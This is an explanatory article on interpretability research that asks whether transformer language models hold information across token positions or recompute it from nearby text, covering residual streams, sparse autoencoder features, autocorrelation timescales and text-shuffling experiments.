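# How to tell whether a transformer holds information across positions or only reflects the text in front of it

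## What it means for a transformer to hold information across positions

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a long list of numbers for each token, and uses those numbers to predict the next token. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, have found patterns in these numbers that stay active for tens or even hundreds of tokens. Such a pattern could be a form of memory, in which the network carries forward information from early in the text. Or the text may stay the same kind of text, so that the network repeatedly computes the same result from the words nearby. Recordings of the activity look alike in both cases, so telling them apart requires experiments, and designing those experiments requires a fairly exact understanding of how information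 moves through a transformer.

### Positions, layers and the residual stream

Suppose a company's privacy notice is 600 tokens long and opens with the words "Privacy Notice". A clause near token 50 says that Delaware law governs, and most of what follows consists of phrases like "pursuant to" and "the Company shall". A paragraph around token 300, about sixty tokens long, covers parking and the front desk's opening hours and could appear on any office's website. Just before token 580, a sentence begins "Any dispute shall go before the courts of".

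Each token sits at a numbered position. The network runs every position through a stack of layers (26 in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google) and builds up one vector per position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes that vector as a residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer takes the vector as input and adds its own output to it. At any depth, the vector is the sum of the initial encoding and all the layer outputs so far. The 600-token notice therefore has 600 residual streams.

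A layer has a feed-forward part (the MLP) and an attention part. The MLP, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes, processes each position independently. Attention consists of several heads, and these are the only components that move anything between positions. In the notation of *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), which sets aside normalisation and positional encoding, the stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is

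$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + \sum_j a_t^{\ell j} + m_t^{\ell}$$

with $a_t^{\ell j}$ coming from head $j$ and $m_t^{\ell}$ from the MLP. A head computes a query from the stream at its own position, $q_t = h_t^{\ell-1}W_Q$. From the stream at every position $i$ up to and including $t$ it computes a key, $k_i = h_i^{\ell-1}W_K$, and a value, $v_i = h_i^{\ell-1}W_V$. It compares the query with all the keys and turns the scores into weights $A_{t,i}$ that sum to one. Then it adds up the values in those proportions, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, and writes it into the stream at $t$.

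Every quantity that comes from another position carries the superscript $\ell-1$. The vector at position 301 after layer 12 therefore depends on what position 300 and every position before it held on entering layer 12, not on the vector at position 300 after layer 12. So two neighbouring positions can show the same pattern in the same layer without either having passed it to the other. Without attention, no information moves between positions. The simplest model that Elhage and colleagues consider has no layers, so it can predict the next token only from the present one.

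In older recurrent networks, by contrast, the state at one token is an input to the computation at the next. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) adds a similar link to a transformer. Each layer blends its output from the previous position into the current vector, with learned weights of roughly 2.4 to 3.5 percent. Each layer must then process position 300 before position 301, so Aviss uses an approximation to train on all positions in parallel. Ordinary transformers lack this link and can train in parallel without an approximation.

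Information can cross between positions only once per layer. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so information passed only between immediate neighbours could travel at most 26 positions. Such a chain cannot explain a pattern that lasts from the title of the notice to token 580. Either some attention head reads from much further back, or the evidence recurs in the text.

Attention heads can draw on many earlier positions. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) count 64,000 links between heads and earlier positions behind the prediction at token 101 in Meta's Llama 3 70B (8 heads, 80 layers, 100 earlier positions). Each link carries 128 numbers. They also note that when a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually recomputes the stored keys and values from the transcript and gets almost exactly the old ones back. Whatever a transformer holds at a position is therefore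 a function of the tokens so far. "Holding information" must then mean that what the model has at a position came from farther back than the nearby words, since it cannot mean having something that the text lacks.

"Persist" can also mean that information lasts through the layers at a single position. Elhage and colleagues write that information, once added to a residual stream, stays there unless another layer deletes it. This doesn't imply that the information carries over to the next token.

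### Directions and sparse autoencoder features

A residual-stream vector has hundreds or thousands of components, and Elhage and colleagues point out that nothing singles out the individual components as the meaningful units. Researchers instead look at directions, which are fixed unit vectors $d$ in the same space. Projecting the vector at position $t$ onto a direction gives one number, $d \cdot h_t$. Suppose one direction gives high values on legal prose and low values on recipes. Its projection might rise within the first line of the notice and stay high to the end. This is persistence, and observing it doesn't establish what causes it. Gemma-2-2B has directions whose projections stay correlated with themselves for tens of tokens, and many of these directions track a web page's register or formatting.

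Many of the directions that researchers study come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small second network, trained on recorded activations, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$h \approx b + \sum_f z_f\, w_f$$

Here each $w_f$ is the direction of one feature, $z_f$ is how active that feature is, and nearly all the $z_f$ are zero. The dictionary has many more features than the space has dimensions. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), for example, uses about 32,000 features for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), Anthropic built the first end-to-end SAE for a transformer language model, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope later provided SAEs for all layers of the Gemma 2 family.

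A standard SAE works on one position at a time. It decomposes a given vector at token 400 the same way whether the "legal notice" component came from the title or from the word "pursuant" at token 399. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) treats SAE features as imperfect stand-ins for the hidden variables behind a text, and persistence as one variable encoded at two positions in aligned directions. A feature can meet that condition whether the model carried the information forward from the title or inferred it again from nearby words.

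### Four routes to the same position

The least demanding way for a direction to persist across positions is local recomputation. At token 400, the network recognises legal prose from the legal phrasing in the last ten words, and it would do the same if the clause stood alone on a page. It repeats this at token 401, and the direction persists for as long as the text stays legal. This process still uses attention, because "the" on its own has no register and the heads must draw on neighbouring words, but it is local because the heads reach back only a short distance.

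In re-reading, an attention head at token 330, in the middle of the parking paragraph, attends to the title and copies "legal notice" from it. A head at token 331 does the same. The "legal notice" direction persists even though no position in the paragraph has passed anything to the next.

In a relay, token 330 gets the information from an intermediate position that has already collected it, such as the full stop that ends clause 4. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 small completes short template reviews that end "This movie is". Attention heads wrote the review's sentiment onto the word "movie", which has none of its own, and heads at the final token read it from there. They also read it directly from the review's adjective and verb, so a single prediction combined relay with re-reading. *Inside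 the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines words that a model receives in several fragments. The experimenters replaced the activations at the middle fragments with activations from a failed run that had the same fragments at those positions. The score for assembling the word at its last fragment fell by up to 9 percent in three-token words and 21 percent in five-token words. Because the middle fragments had not changed, the loss had to come from what those positions had gathered from elsewhere. Both findings involve short distances and a single destination, so they show that relays exist but leave open whether a relay keeps a direction active over hundreds of tokens.

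When a transformer retrieves information only on demand, the positions in between carry no trace of it. The notice names Delaware near token 50, and the name isn't used again for the next five hundred tokens. At "the courts of", an attention head retrieves the name from its earlier position. Someone who searched the middle of the notice for a persistent "Delaware" direction would find nothing, but would be wrong to conclude that the model had lost the information.

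In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep a running record of where objects are. Their texts place objects in seven boxes, add, remove and move some of them, and then ask what one box contains. If a model kept such a record, every object's location should be available at the final token, where a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could find it. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of every object stayed below 0.3 accuracy on the objects the text had mentioned, where chance was about 0.12. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question reached about 0.9, where chance was 0.5. A linear probe can miss information that isn't encoded linearly, and 0.3 is still above chance, but the location probes did much worse than the probes for the box in question. Tang and colleagues conclude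 that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once the question becomes clear, instead of keeping a running record.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in which the answer stays at its source token until a question requires it. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's emotion vectors represent the emotion relevant at the current token. They do not maintain a character's emotional state by themselves, but the model can recover that state by attending to earlier positions.

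None of this settles the case of the legal notice. The contents of a box change over the course of the text but the register of a notice stays the same, so a network could well fetch the contents when needed and keep the register present throughout.

### Passive reflection and active maintenance

In passive reflection, a direction is active at successive positions because the text at each position supplies the same local evidence, from which the model recomputes the direction. In active maintenance, the direction persists at positions where local evidence would not be enough, because the model re-reads or relays earlier information. Retrieval on demand is neither, because it doesn't produce a persistent direction.

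The condition about local evidence is essential. At token 400, a head may well fetch "legal notice" from the title, but the surrounding legal phrasing would have activated the direction anyway. The parking paragraph distinguishes the two explanations, because the curve falls within a few words of the paragraph's start if the model is passively reflecting the text but stays high if it is actively maintaining the information.

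A claim of active maintenance needs to specify a window, meaning how many preceding tokens count as local evidence. If the window is ten tokens, most of the parking paragraph has no legal wording within range. If it is a hundred, every token in the paragraph has some, and the same curve counts as passive reflection.

Local evidence means evidence in the nearby tokens themselves, not in their residual streams. The residual stream at token 329 may already contain information from the title, and attention at token 330 can read it from there. Someone who measured only attention distance would record a distance of one token and miss that the information came from the title.

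The two explanations can hold together. Because the residual stream is a sum, so is the projection on any direction:

$$d\cdot h_t^{\ell} \;=\; d\cdot h_t^{0} \;+\; \sum_{\ell'\le\ell}\Big(d\cdot m_t^{\ell'} \;+\; \sum_j\sum_{i\le t} A_{t,i}^{\ell' j}\; d\cdot\big(v_i^{\ell' j}W_O^{\ell' j}\big)\Big)$$

The last term has one entry for each source position $i$. Part of the activation at token 330 may come from the title, part from the last full stop, and part from the word "visitors" two tokens back. These entries don't fully show where the information originated, because the entry for position 329 may include information that position picked up from the title, and the MLP terms blend whatever reached them. Still, the entries suggest that the answer to whether a given direction holds information across positions will often be a proportion rather than a yes or no.

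### Source, use and training

Three questions about a persistent direction are easy to confuse. One is where the information at a given position came from. Passive reflection and active maintenance are answers only to that question.

Another question is whether the model uses the information at this position. Experimenters usually test this by removing the direction that encodes the information and checking whether the output changes. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from a model that was classifying one-sentence film reviews, the model lost 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy, and nearly half of that loss came from the commas alone. The model therefore used the sentiment information that had collected at the commas. It is less clear whether that information came from distant tokens, because the words that express sentiment in a one-sentence review are seldom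 far away. In any case, showing that a model uses information does not show where the information came from, since a register direction that the network rebuilds from scratch at every token can still help it predict "hereinafter".

The remaining question is whether training favoured storing this information for later, which is the only sense in which a model could keep it "deliberately". At token 50 the network has no access to token 580, so it cannot choose to save "Delaware" for the clause about courts, and its weights are fixed while it processes the notice. But training adjusts those weights to reduce prediction error at all positions together, and later positions draw on earlier ones through attention. An error at token 580 can therefore change what the network learns to compute at token 50, even if that computation doesn't help predict token 51. Researchers call this pre-caching. The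 alternative, called breadcrumbs, is that the computation does help predict token 51 and later positions happen to use it as well.

Prakash and colleagues suggest, but do not test, a reason a model might store information for later: training gives it no way to predict which questions will come, so it would help to put useful facts where later tokens can access them. Beckmann and Butlin cite a case in which Claude was writing the second line of a rhyming couplet. A feature for the line's last word, "rabbit", was active at the line break, before the line had begun, and they compare this feature to an intention. The case suggests storing for later, but knowing the rhyme may also help predict the first word of the new line, in which case breadcrumbs would explain the feature equally well.

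### The term in neuroscience

"Active maintenance" is a term from research on working memory, the capacity of people and animals to keep something in mind for a few seconds. In a typical experiment, an animal sees a cue, waits through a delay after the cue disappears, and then responds. Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex keep firing through the delay, and many neuroscientists took this firing to be the memory itself. A rival account proposes "activity-silent" storage, in which short-lived changes in the connections between neurons hold the item while firing dies down, and a later signal reactivates the memory. The delay serves the same purpose as the parking paragraph, since it removes the cue. Persistent directions resemble the sustained firing, and retrieval on demand is closer to the silent store. The resemblance is limited because neurons can keep one another firing through recurrent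 connections, and a transformer has no such loop between positions. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that Claude's Assistant character has an emotional state in the form of persistent neural activity, and they note that a transformer, unlike biological recurrent networks, can attend to its earlier representations.

For the legal-register direction in the notice, passive reflection and active maintenance lead to these predictions:

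| What the experimenter does | Passive reflection | Active maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Record the projection along the ordinary legal clauses | High throughout | High throughout |
| Record it in the parking paragraph, past the first few words | Falls to the level of everyday prose | Stays above that level |
| Move the parking paragraph into a recipe | Same level as in the notice | Lower than in the notice |
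| Block attention, in every layer, from the parking paragraph to all text before it | No change past the first few words | Falls |
| Replace the activations at the title with those from a recipe's title | No change in the parking paragraph | Falls under re-reading; under relay, may fall only if the intermediate positions change too |
| Delete the direction while the model runs | Predictions get worse if the model uses it | Predictions get worse if the model uses it |

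## Measuring persistence in recorded activations

The least intrusive way to study persistence is to run a model on ordinary text, save its activations, and calculate how long patterns in them last. The usual tool is autocorrelation, the correlation between a series of numbers and the same series shifted by a number of steps called the lag. If the activation's projection onto a direction is above its average at token 400 and is usually still above it ten tokens later, the autocorrelation at lag 10 is positive. If the value at token 400 doesn't help predict the value at token 410, it is zero.

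Activations can be autocorrelated even where no information has moved between positions. Cagnetta and Acevedo work this out for the embedding layer, which replaces each token with a fixed vector before any other processing. If every word in the vocabulary had its own perpendicular vector of the same length, the autocorrelation at lag $\tau$ would be proportional to

$$P(X_T = X_{T-\tau}) - \sum_i P(X=i)^2$$

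This is the probability that the same token occurs at both positions, minus the probability that it would do so by chance. Words repeat in text, as "company" does throughout a privacy notice, so the embeddings are autocorrelated before the model processes them. Deeper layers start from these embeddings.

### Timescales of single directions

*The Residual Stream Has a Geometry of Time*, a preliminary study posted on the Alignment Forum in 2026, measured how long individual directions stay correlated with themselves. It used residual stream activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, about halfway up the model, where each vector has 2,304 components. The text was 5,000 web pages of 1,024 tokens each from C4, a large public collection. The author used 4,000 pages to find directions, 500 for validation and 500 for testing.

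The calculation for one direction $d$ has three steps. First, project every activation in document $n$ onto $d$, which gives a series $p_{n,1}, p_{n,2}, \dots$ Then subtract the document's own mean:

$$\tilde p_{n,t} = p_{n,t} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} p_{n,s}$$

Finally, correlate the series with itself at each lag $k$ within each document, average the results over all $N$ documents, and find the first lag at which the average falls below a fixed threshold $\theta$:

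$$\rho(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \operatorname{corr}_t\big(\tilde p_{n,t},\, \tilde p_{n,t+k}\big), \qquad \text{timescale}(d) = \min\{k : \rho(k) < \theta\}$$

The author also smoothed the curve over five neighbouring lags, so that a single noisy value could not end it early.

Subtracting the mean strongly affects which directions count as slow, because it removes anything that stays constant from the first token to the last. Without the subtraction, a direction whose values in some document were all well above zero would look correlated at every lag. Suppose the "legal notice" direction stayed at 5 throughout the notice, apart from small random fluctuations. After the subtraction, only the fluctuations would be left, and the timescale would be one token. A direction has a long timescale if it changes slowly within documents, for example by staying high through the legal clauses and low through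 a long list of links. A direction whose projection drifted steadily upwards with position would also count as slow.

Few directions picked at random will be slow, so the author also searched for slow ones. The search looks for directions whose present value predicts their later values. Let $C_0$ be the covariance matrix of the activations and $\bar C$ a combination of the covariances between activations several lags apart, made symmetric so that it treats forward and backward shifts alike. The search finds the directions that maximise

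$$\frac{d^\top \bar C\, d}{d^\top (C_0 + \epsilon I)\, d}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The numerator is large when the projection covaries with itself across lags. The denominator is the projection's variance, so a direction gains nothing by merely having large values. The author notes that the method closely resembles slow feature analysis, which Wiskott and Sejnowski published in 2002.

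The study compared 256 of these time-lagged directions with 512 random ones and with 256 from principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. The 90th-percentile timescale was 17 tokens for the time-lagged directions and 1 token for both other groups. So for at least nine out of ten random or PCA directions, the correlation had dropped below the threshold by the next token.

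Slowness was also concentrated in a few directions. The author defined a direction's excess as its timescale minus the median timescale of random directions, and found that about 31 directions carried 80 percent of the total excess. That number depends on which directions were in the pool, but it is small compared with 2,304.

A search can pick out a few slow directions by chance, even when all their neighbours are fast. To check for this, the author drew 512 random directions from the span of the 31 directions, meaning all the directions their combinations can produce, and did the same for the leading PCA directions. A direction counted as slow if it was slower than 95 percent of random directions from the whole space.

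| Directions drawn from | Dimensions | Median timescale (tokens) | Share that counted as slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span of the slow directions | 31 | 25 | 100% |
| Leading PCA directions | 31 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Leading PCA directions | 128 | 1 | 29% |
| Leading PCA directions | 256 | 1 | 15% |

Nine in ten directions inside the slow span had timescales between 10 and 82 tokens, so there is a slow subspace and not just a set of slow axes. Timescales varied widely within it, and the slowest direction reached 492 tokens, nearly half the length of a document. Random mixtures of the slowest three directions had a median timescale of 201 tokens, compared with 87 for the slowest eight and 30 for the slowest thirteen. Mixtures of only the directions ranked 17 to 31 still had a median of 14 tokens.

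The participation ratio, $(\sum_i x_i)^2 / \sum_i x_i^2$, summarises this unevenness. It equals 31 if 31 items contribute equally and 1 if a single item contributes everything. The ratio was about 28 for the geometry of the directions, so they are nearly independent. It was about 5 for their excess timescales, so a handful of directions account for most of the persistence.

It may seem odd that the directions along which activations vary most are individually fast, when mixtures of them can be slow. PCA chooses its directions so that their projections are uncorrelated at the same token. This says nothing about how one projection relates to another ten tokens later. If $d = \sum_i a_i u_i$ is a mixture of PCA directions $u_i$, its covariance at lag $k$ is

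$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i a_j\, \Gamma_{ij}(k)$$

where $\Gamma_{ij}(k)$ is the covariance between component $i$ at one token and component $j$ at a token $k$ steps later. The terms with $i \neq j$ vanish at lag 0 but can be large at other lags.

PCA can obscure a slowly changing signal. Suppose an activation consists of 100 independent signals of equal variance, one that changes slowly and 99 that take new random values at every token. PCA chooses directions by variance, which is the same in every direction here, so it may return components that each contain one percent of the slow signal. Every component then has an autocorrelation of at most 0.01, even though the right linear combination of them recovers the slow signal exactly. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 31 PCA directions contained only 9 percent of the slow subspace, and the top 256 contained 52 percent.

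The results were stable across the training, validation and test pages. The author discloses looking at the test pages before fixing the rules for the subspace analysis, which makes those test results exploratory, but the validation pages gave nearly the same numbers. All the results come from one layer of one model on one collection of web text, and the author makes no broader claim. Within those limits, the study establishes persistence well, but not where it comes from.

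### A reader and a holder with the same curve

If a text switches between two topics, coded +1 and −1, with probability 0.02 at each token, a topic lasts 50 tokens on average. Adjacent tokens share a topic 98 percent of the time, so the product of their codes averages $0.98 - 0.02 = 0.96$. For tokens $k$ positions apart, the average is $0.96^k$.

Now suppose every token carries a cue to the topic, and the cue is right 90 percent of the time. A local reader copies the cue at the current token and keeps nothing from earlier. The average product of cue and topic is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so the reader's autocorrelation at any lag of one or more is

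$$0.8 \times 0.96^k \times 0.8 = 0.64 \times 0.96^k$$

A holder works differently. It knows the topic from earlier text, and its activation equals the topic plus independent random noise with variance 0.5625. The noise adds nothing to the covariance between two different positions, which is $0.96^k$, but it raises the total variance to 1.5625. The holder's autocorrelation is therefore

$$\frac{0.96^k}{1.5625} = 0.64 \times 0.96^k$$

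The curves are the same at every lag. With a threshold of $1/e$, about 0.37, both mechanisms have a timescale of 14 tokens. More data would not help tell them apart, because the curves would be equal even with infinite text.

The activations of the reader and the holder differ once the cues stop. Suppose the topic is +1 and the next ten tokens carry no cue. The reader's activation falls to 0 because there is nothing to copy. The holder's activation still carries the earlier topic, although the topic may have switched without a cue in the meantime. If the holder discounts for possible switches, its activation after ten tokens is on average $0.96^{10}$, about 0.66.

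| | Local reader | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation at lag 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Autocorrelation at lag 10 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Autocorrelation at lag 50 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Average activation after ten tokens without cues, when the topic was +1 | 0 | 0.66 |

The reader's activation is always exactly +1 or −1, while the holder's noise can give it any value, so a statistic could use that difference to separate them. The difference disappears if the holder's noise instead flips the activation's sign at random 10 percent of the time. The reader and the holder then have the same probability of producing any given sequence of values, so no calculation on the recorded activations alone can tell them apart.

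A calculation that also uses the text might distinguish a model that holds information across positions from one that only reflects the current text. When one token in ten carries a misleading cue, such as "pursuant" in a recipe, the model that only reflects the text follows the cue every time, while the other model's errors are unrelated to those cues. Using this difference requires knowing which words are cues and which topic each one points to, and in real text the evidence for a topic is seldom confined to a single word.

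The same problem applies to the 17-token and 25-token timescales in Gemma-2-2B. Shuffling the tokens removes nearly all of that persistence, and the slow directions mostly track features such as a web page's register and formatting, which are evident every few words on ordinary pages. A direction that reflected only the register of the nearby text would still have a long timescale, because register changes slowly.

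### Alignment with attention outputs

Only attention moves information between positions, so the next question is whether attention writes to the slow directions. *The Residual Stream Has a Geometry of Time* measures how much of each direction lies in the subspace of attention outputs. The overlap of a unit direction $d$ with a subspace is $\lVert P d\rVert^2$, where $P$ is the matrix that projects onto the subspace, and it runs from 0 to 1.

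The raw overlap is hard to interpret. A few high-variance directions dominate the residual stream, attention writes into that stream, and so almost any two subspaces drawn from it will overlap. The author therefore subtracted the direction's overlap with a PCA subspace of the same dimension:

$$\text{excess} = \lVert P_{\text{attention}}\, d\rVert^2 - \lVert P_{\text{PCA}}\, d\rVert^2$$

The slow directions had a positive median excess, far above the average for random directions relative to the spread of the random scores. The evidence for a similar overlap with the MLPs was weaker and appeared only in late layers. The correction can hide a strong overlap. Leading PCA directions overlap with attention outputs even more than the slow directions do, but they get a low excess because they lie entirely in the PCA subspace it subtracts.

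The author calls this analysis exploratory and says it does not prove that attention causally maintains state in the slow subspace. The overlap also cannot distinguish passive reflection from active maintenance, because local recomputation uses attention too. A register direction would overlap with attention outputs even if no head attended to anything before the current sentence.

### Growth with depth

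Cagnetta and Acevedo measure the autocorrelation of whole activations instead of single directions. For layer $\ell$ they define

$$c_\ell(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi^{(\ell)}_{T-\tau}\cdot \phi^{(\ell)}_{T}\big]$$

where $\phi^{(\ell)}_T$ is the activation at the last token of a sample and $\phi^{(\ell)}_{T-\tau}$ the activation $\tau$ tokens earlier. Before taking the product they subtract the average activation at each position, calculated over 500 text samples, and rescale the result. They do not subtract each document's own mean. A legal notice that differs from the average document in the same way at every token therefore adds to $c_\ell(\tau)$ at every lag, whereas the timescale measure would ignore it.

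Cagnetta and Acevedo applied this measurement to five models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and the smaller Pythia-160M) and found the same general pattern in all five. In the shallowest layers, the autocorrelation decays within a few tokens. It gets larger with depth, and in the deepest layers it reaches a plateau that extends across the whole sample. The increase from layer to layer is clear in the Gemma and Llama models but less regular in Pythia. They clipped the activations first to limit the influence of a few enormous values, but repeating the measurement on Gemma 2 9B without clipping gave the same pattern.

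The plateau is an offset that all tokens of a sample share. Each activation is the sample's mean plus a deviation, $\phi_t = m + \delta_t$, and when Cagnetta and Acevedo kept only the deviations, the plateau vanished. The persistence of the deviations still grew through the first half of the network but then levelled off, so the continued growth in the deepest layers comes from the shared mean. They do not treat this mean as an artefact, since it may well encode something relevant throughout the document.

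Autocorrelation can grow with depth because later layers maintain information or because they read the local text more accurately. Later layers come after more rounds of attention and can draw on more distant text, so active maintenance would fit the growth. But the local reader from the example produces the same growth if its reading improves with depth. A reader whose cue is right with probability $q$ has autocorrelation $(2q-1)^2 \times 0.96^k$. The leading factor rises from 0.16 when the cue is right 70 percent of the time to 0.64 at 90 percent and 0.96 at 99 percent. If the topic never changes within a document, the factor $0.96^k$ becomes 1 and the curve is a plateau whose height rises with $q$. A network that recognises legal phrasing more reliably at layer 20 than at layer 5 would therefore show a higher plateau at layer 20 without carrying anything forward.

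Cagnetta and Acevedo also compared the autocorrelations with how long SAE features stay on. For each of the 1,000 most active features in each layer, they measured the average number of consecutive tokens the feature stayed active each time it switched on. Most of these runs are short. In Gemma 2 2B, the mean rose from 1.1 tokens at the bottom of the network to 1.8. Only a small minority of features stay on for tens of tokens, much as slow directions are a small part of the residual stream.

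To compare the two measures, they added up $c_\ell(\tau)$ over all lags to get one number per layer and correlated it across layers with the mean length of the episodes. On The Pile, a large collection of mixed text, the results were:

| Model | Correlation, full activations | Correlation, sample means removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.81 | 0.96 |
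| Llama-3-8B | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.79 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each point is a layer, and any two quantities that rise with depth will correlate across layers. The coefficient for Pythia-160M rests on only about six points, because the model has twelve layers and every second one was measured. The correlation is also partly due to how the quantities are defined, since a feature that is active at two positions adds the same direction to both activations and so raises their product. The result does support using SAE features as a rough guide to what makes activations similar across positions, but it doesn't show why a feature stays active.

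Measured episode lengths depend on whether a one-token gap counts as an ending. Typically, 5 to 11 percent of episodes end with a single inactive token, after which the same feature becomes active again. Both common kinds of SAE set weak activity to exactly zero, so a feature near the cut-off can drop out for one token while the underlying projection barely changes. When Cagnetta and Acevedo treated the episodes on either side of these gaps as one, mean persistence rose by 10 to 44 percent, depending on the layer, and it still increased with depth.

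### How much of an activation the context explains

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of the activation at one token can be rebuilt from the activations before it, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on text from The Pile. A context of 500 tokens explains up to 80 percent of the variance.

The method takes the activations at the previous $w$ positions and finds the weighted sum of them that comes closest to the current activation $x_t$. In geometric terms, it projects $x_t$ onto the subspace that the earlier activations span. If $\hat x_t$ is the projection, the explained share is

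$$\frac{\sum_i \operatorname{var}(\hat x_{t,i})}{\sum_i \operatorname{var}(x_{t,i})}$$

where $i$ runs over the components of the vector and the variances are taken across many text samples.

Lubana and colleagues compare the result with two baselines, one using random directions and one using the first token. A baseline is necessary because, in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the span of 500 random vectors captures on average $500/2304$, or about 22 percent, of any vector's squared length. With 2,304 independent vectors, the figure would be 100 percent for any text. Eighty percent is well above 22, so the activations of a text do have a lot in common.

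It is less clear how much of this is specific to the text. Activations from all documents vary mainly along the same high-variance directions, so 500 activations from an unrelated web page might also explain far more than 22 percent. Comparing against those would show how much this context contributes. The weights are also fitted using the activation they are meant to reproduce, so the 80 percent measures how well past activations can reconstruct the current one rather than predict it.

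In the 2026 version of *Priors in Time*, Lubana and colleagues ran a stricter test. They trained an attention layer to reconstruct Gemma-2-2B's activations from earlier ones. The layer could use the current activation to choose which earlier ones to draw on, but it had to learn one set of weights for all text instead of fitting new ones for each token. On its own, the layer explained 40 percent of the variance on web text, 33 percent on code and 29 percent on simple stories.

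They also trained a version that splits each activation into a predictable part, drawn from the context, and a novel part. The predictable part made up 74 to 81 percent of the norm but explained only 11 to 17 percent of the variance. A large component can explain little variance if it hardly varies across tokens, so much of the predictable part may be an offset that many tokens share.

The method measures whether activations are similar but not why, so none of these percentages can show whether the model actively maintains information or passively reflects the text in front of it.

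Another of their measurements is somewhat more informative. Lubana and colleagues estimated how many independent directions the activations occupy at each position. They took activations at the same position in many different texts, scaled them to unit length, and computed

$$d_{\text{eff}}(t) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_t\cdot x'_t)^2\big]}$$

where $x_t$ and $x'_t$ come from two different texts. If the activations spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, the result is $k$. In both models it rose steadily with position over several hundred tokens.

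The steady rise suggests that activations late in a text depend on more than their immediate surroundings, but it could also come from changes in the text itself. If a model used only the last ten words, and text had the same character throughout, its activations at token 50 and at token 500 would have the same statistics. But openings are full of titles and stock phrases, and documents grow less alike as they go on, which could produce a rise even in such a model. Lubana and colleagues compared the curve with one from activations whose positions they had shuffled within each text, and the shuffled curve was nearly flat. Shuffling removes any dependence on position, however, including the kind that comes from changes in the text, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations. Even if the rise does reflect distant context, it concerns the activation as a whole, so it would not show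 that any particular direction stays active when nothing in the nearby text supports it.

### Information that persists while its direction changes

A direction can persist even when the model has carried nothing forward, so these measures can give false positives. They can also miss information that does persist, because they compare activations along fixed directions.

Suppose a model has classified a document as legal ($s = +1$) or not ($s = -1$) and stores the answer at every position, but in a direction that turns by 90 degrees with each token. It writes $s$ along one axis at token 1, along a perpendicular axis at token 2, along the reverse of the first axis at token 3, and so on. Anyone who knows the position can recover $s$ exactly from any token's activation. Yet the dot product between neighbouring activations is always zero, and the projection onto any fixed direction in the plane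 of rotation oscillates with a period of four tokens. On the timescale measure, $s$ would look like a fast signal even though it is perfectly preserved.

Cagnetta and Acevedo point out this limitation. A model can write a variable in different directions at different positions, but their $c_\ell(\tau)$ counts the variable only where the directions line up. This is because $c_\ell(\tau)$ is the trace of the matrix $\mathbb{E}[\phi_{T-\tau}\phi_T^\top]$, the sum of its diagonal entries. In the rotating example, the matrix for two neighbouring positions has a single non-zero entry, off the diagonal, so its trace is zero even though the two activations determine each other completely. They suggest comparing the trace with measures that use the full matrix, which would show how much of a layer's persistence lies in fixed directions.

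The search for slow directions in Gemma-2-2B can also miss a steady rotation, even though it starts from full covariance matrices. It makes the matrices symmetric, which discards the part that the rotation produces at lag 1, and then looks for single directions along which activations correlate with their own earlier values.

A code that turns by 90 degrees at every token is artificial, but attention is likely to cause some change of direction. Information that lies along $u$ at the source passes through a head's value and output matrices and arrives at the destination along $uW_VW_O$, which may point in an entirely different direction. If the same head re-reads the title from tokens 330 and 331, both tokens get the information in the same new direction, so that direction persists between them even though it may be absent at the title. In a relay, the information can pass through a different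 head on each hop and change direction every time.

Running values pose a similar difficulty. If a model stores a count as a position along a curve in several dimensions, the activation moves from one direction to another as the count rises. Each direction is active for only part of the range, so its timescale depends on how quickly the count passes through that part, not on how long the model keeps counting.

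## Changing the text: shuffled, spliced and neutral passages

Experimenters cannot tell from recordings on ordinary text whether a model is actively maintaining information or only reflecting the text in front of it, so they can try changing what the model reads. But most changes remove several things at once. Scrambling the privacy notice, for example, removes both its legal phrases and whatever the model could have inferred from them and kept.

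### Shuffling tokens and shuffling activations

As a control, the study that found slow directions in Gemma-2-2B measured the timescales again after randomly shuffling the tokens within each document. The 90th percentile timescale for the slow directions fell from 17 tokens to 1.

A document's overall mix of words is therefore not enough to make a direction slow, since shuffling leaves that mix unchanged. But shuffling also breaks up clusters of related words. If legal terms fill the first half of a page and link text fills the second, a direction that only detected legal terms would be slow on the original page and fast on the shuffled one. The author plans to address this with sentence-level shuffling and paraphrases.

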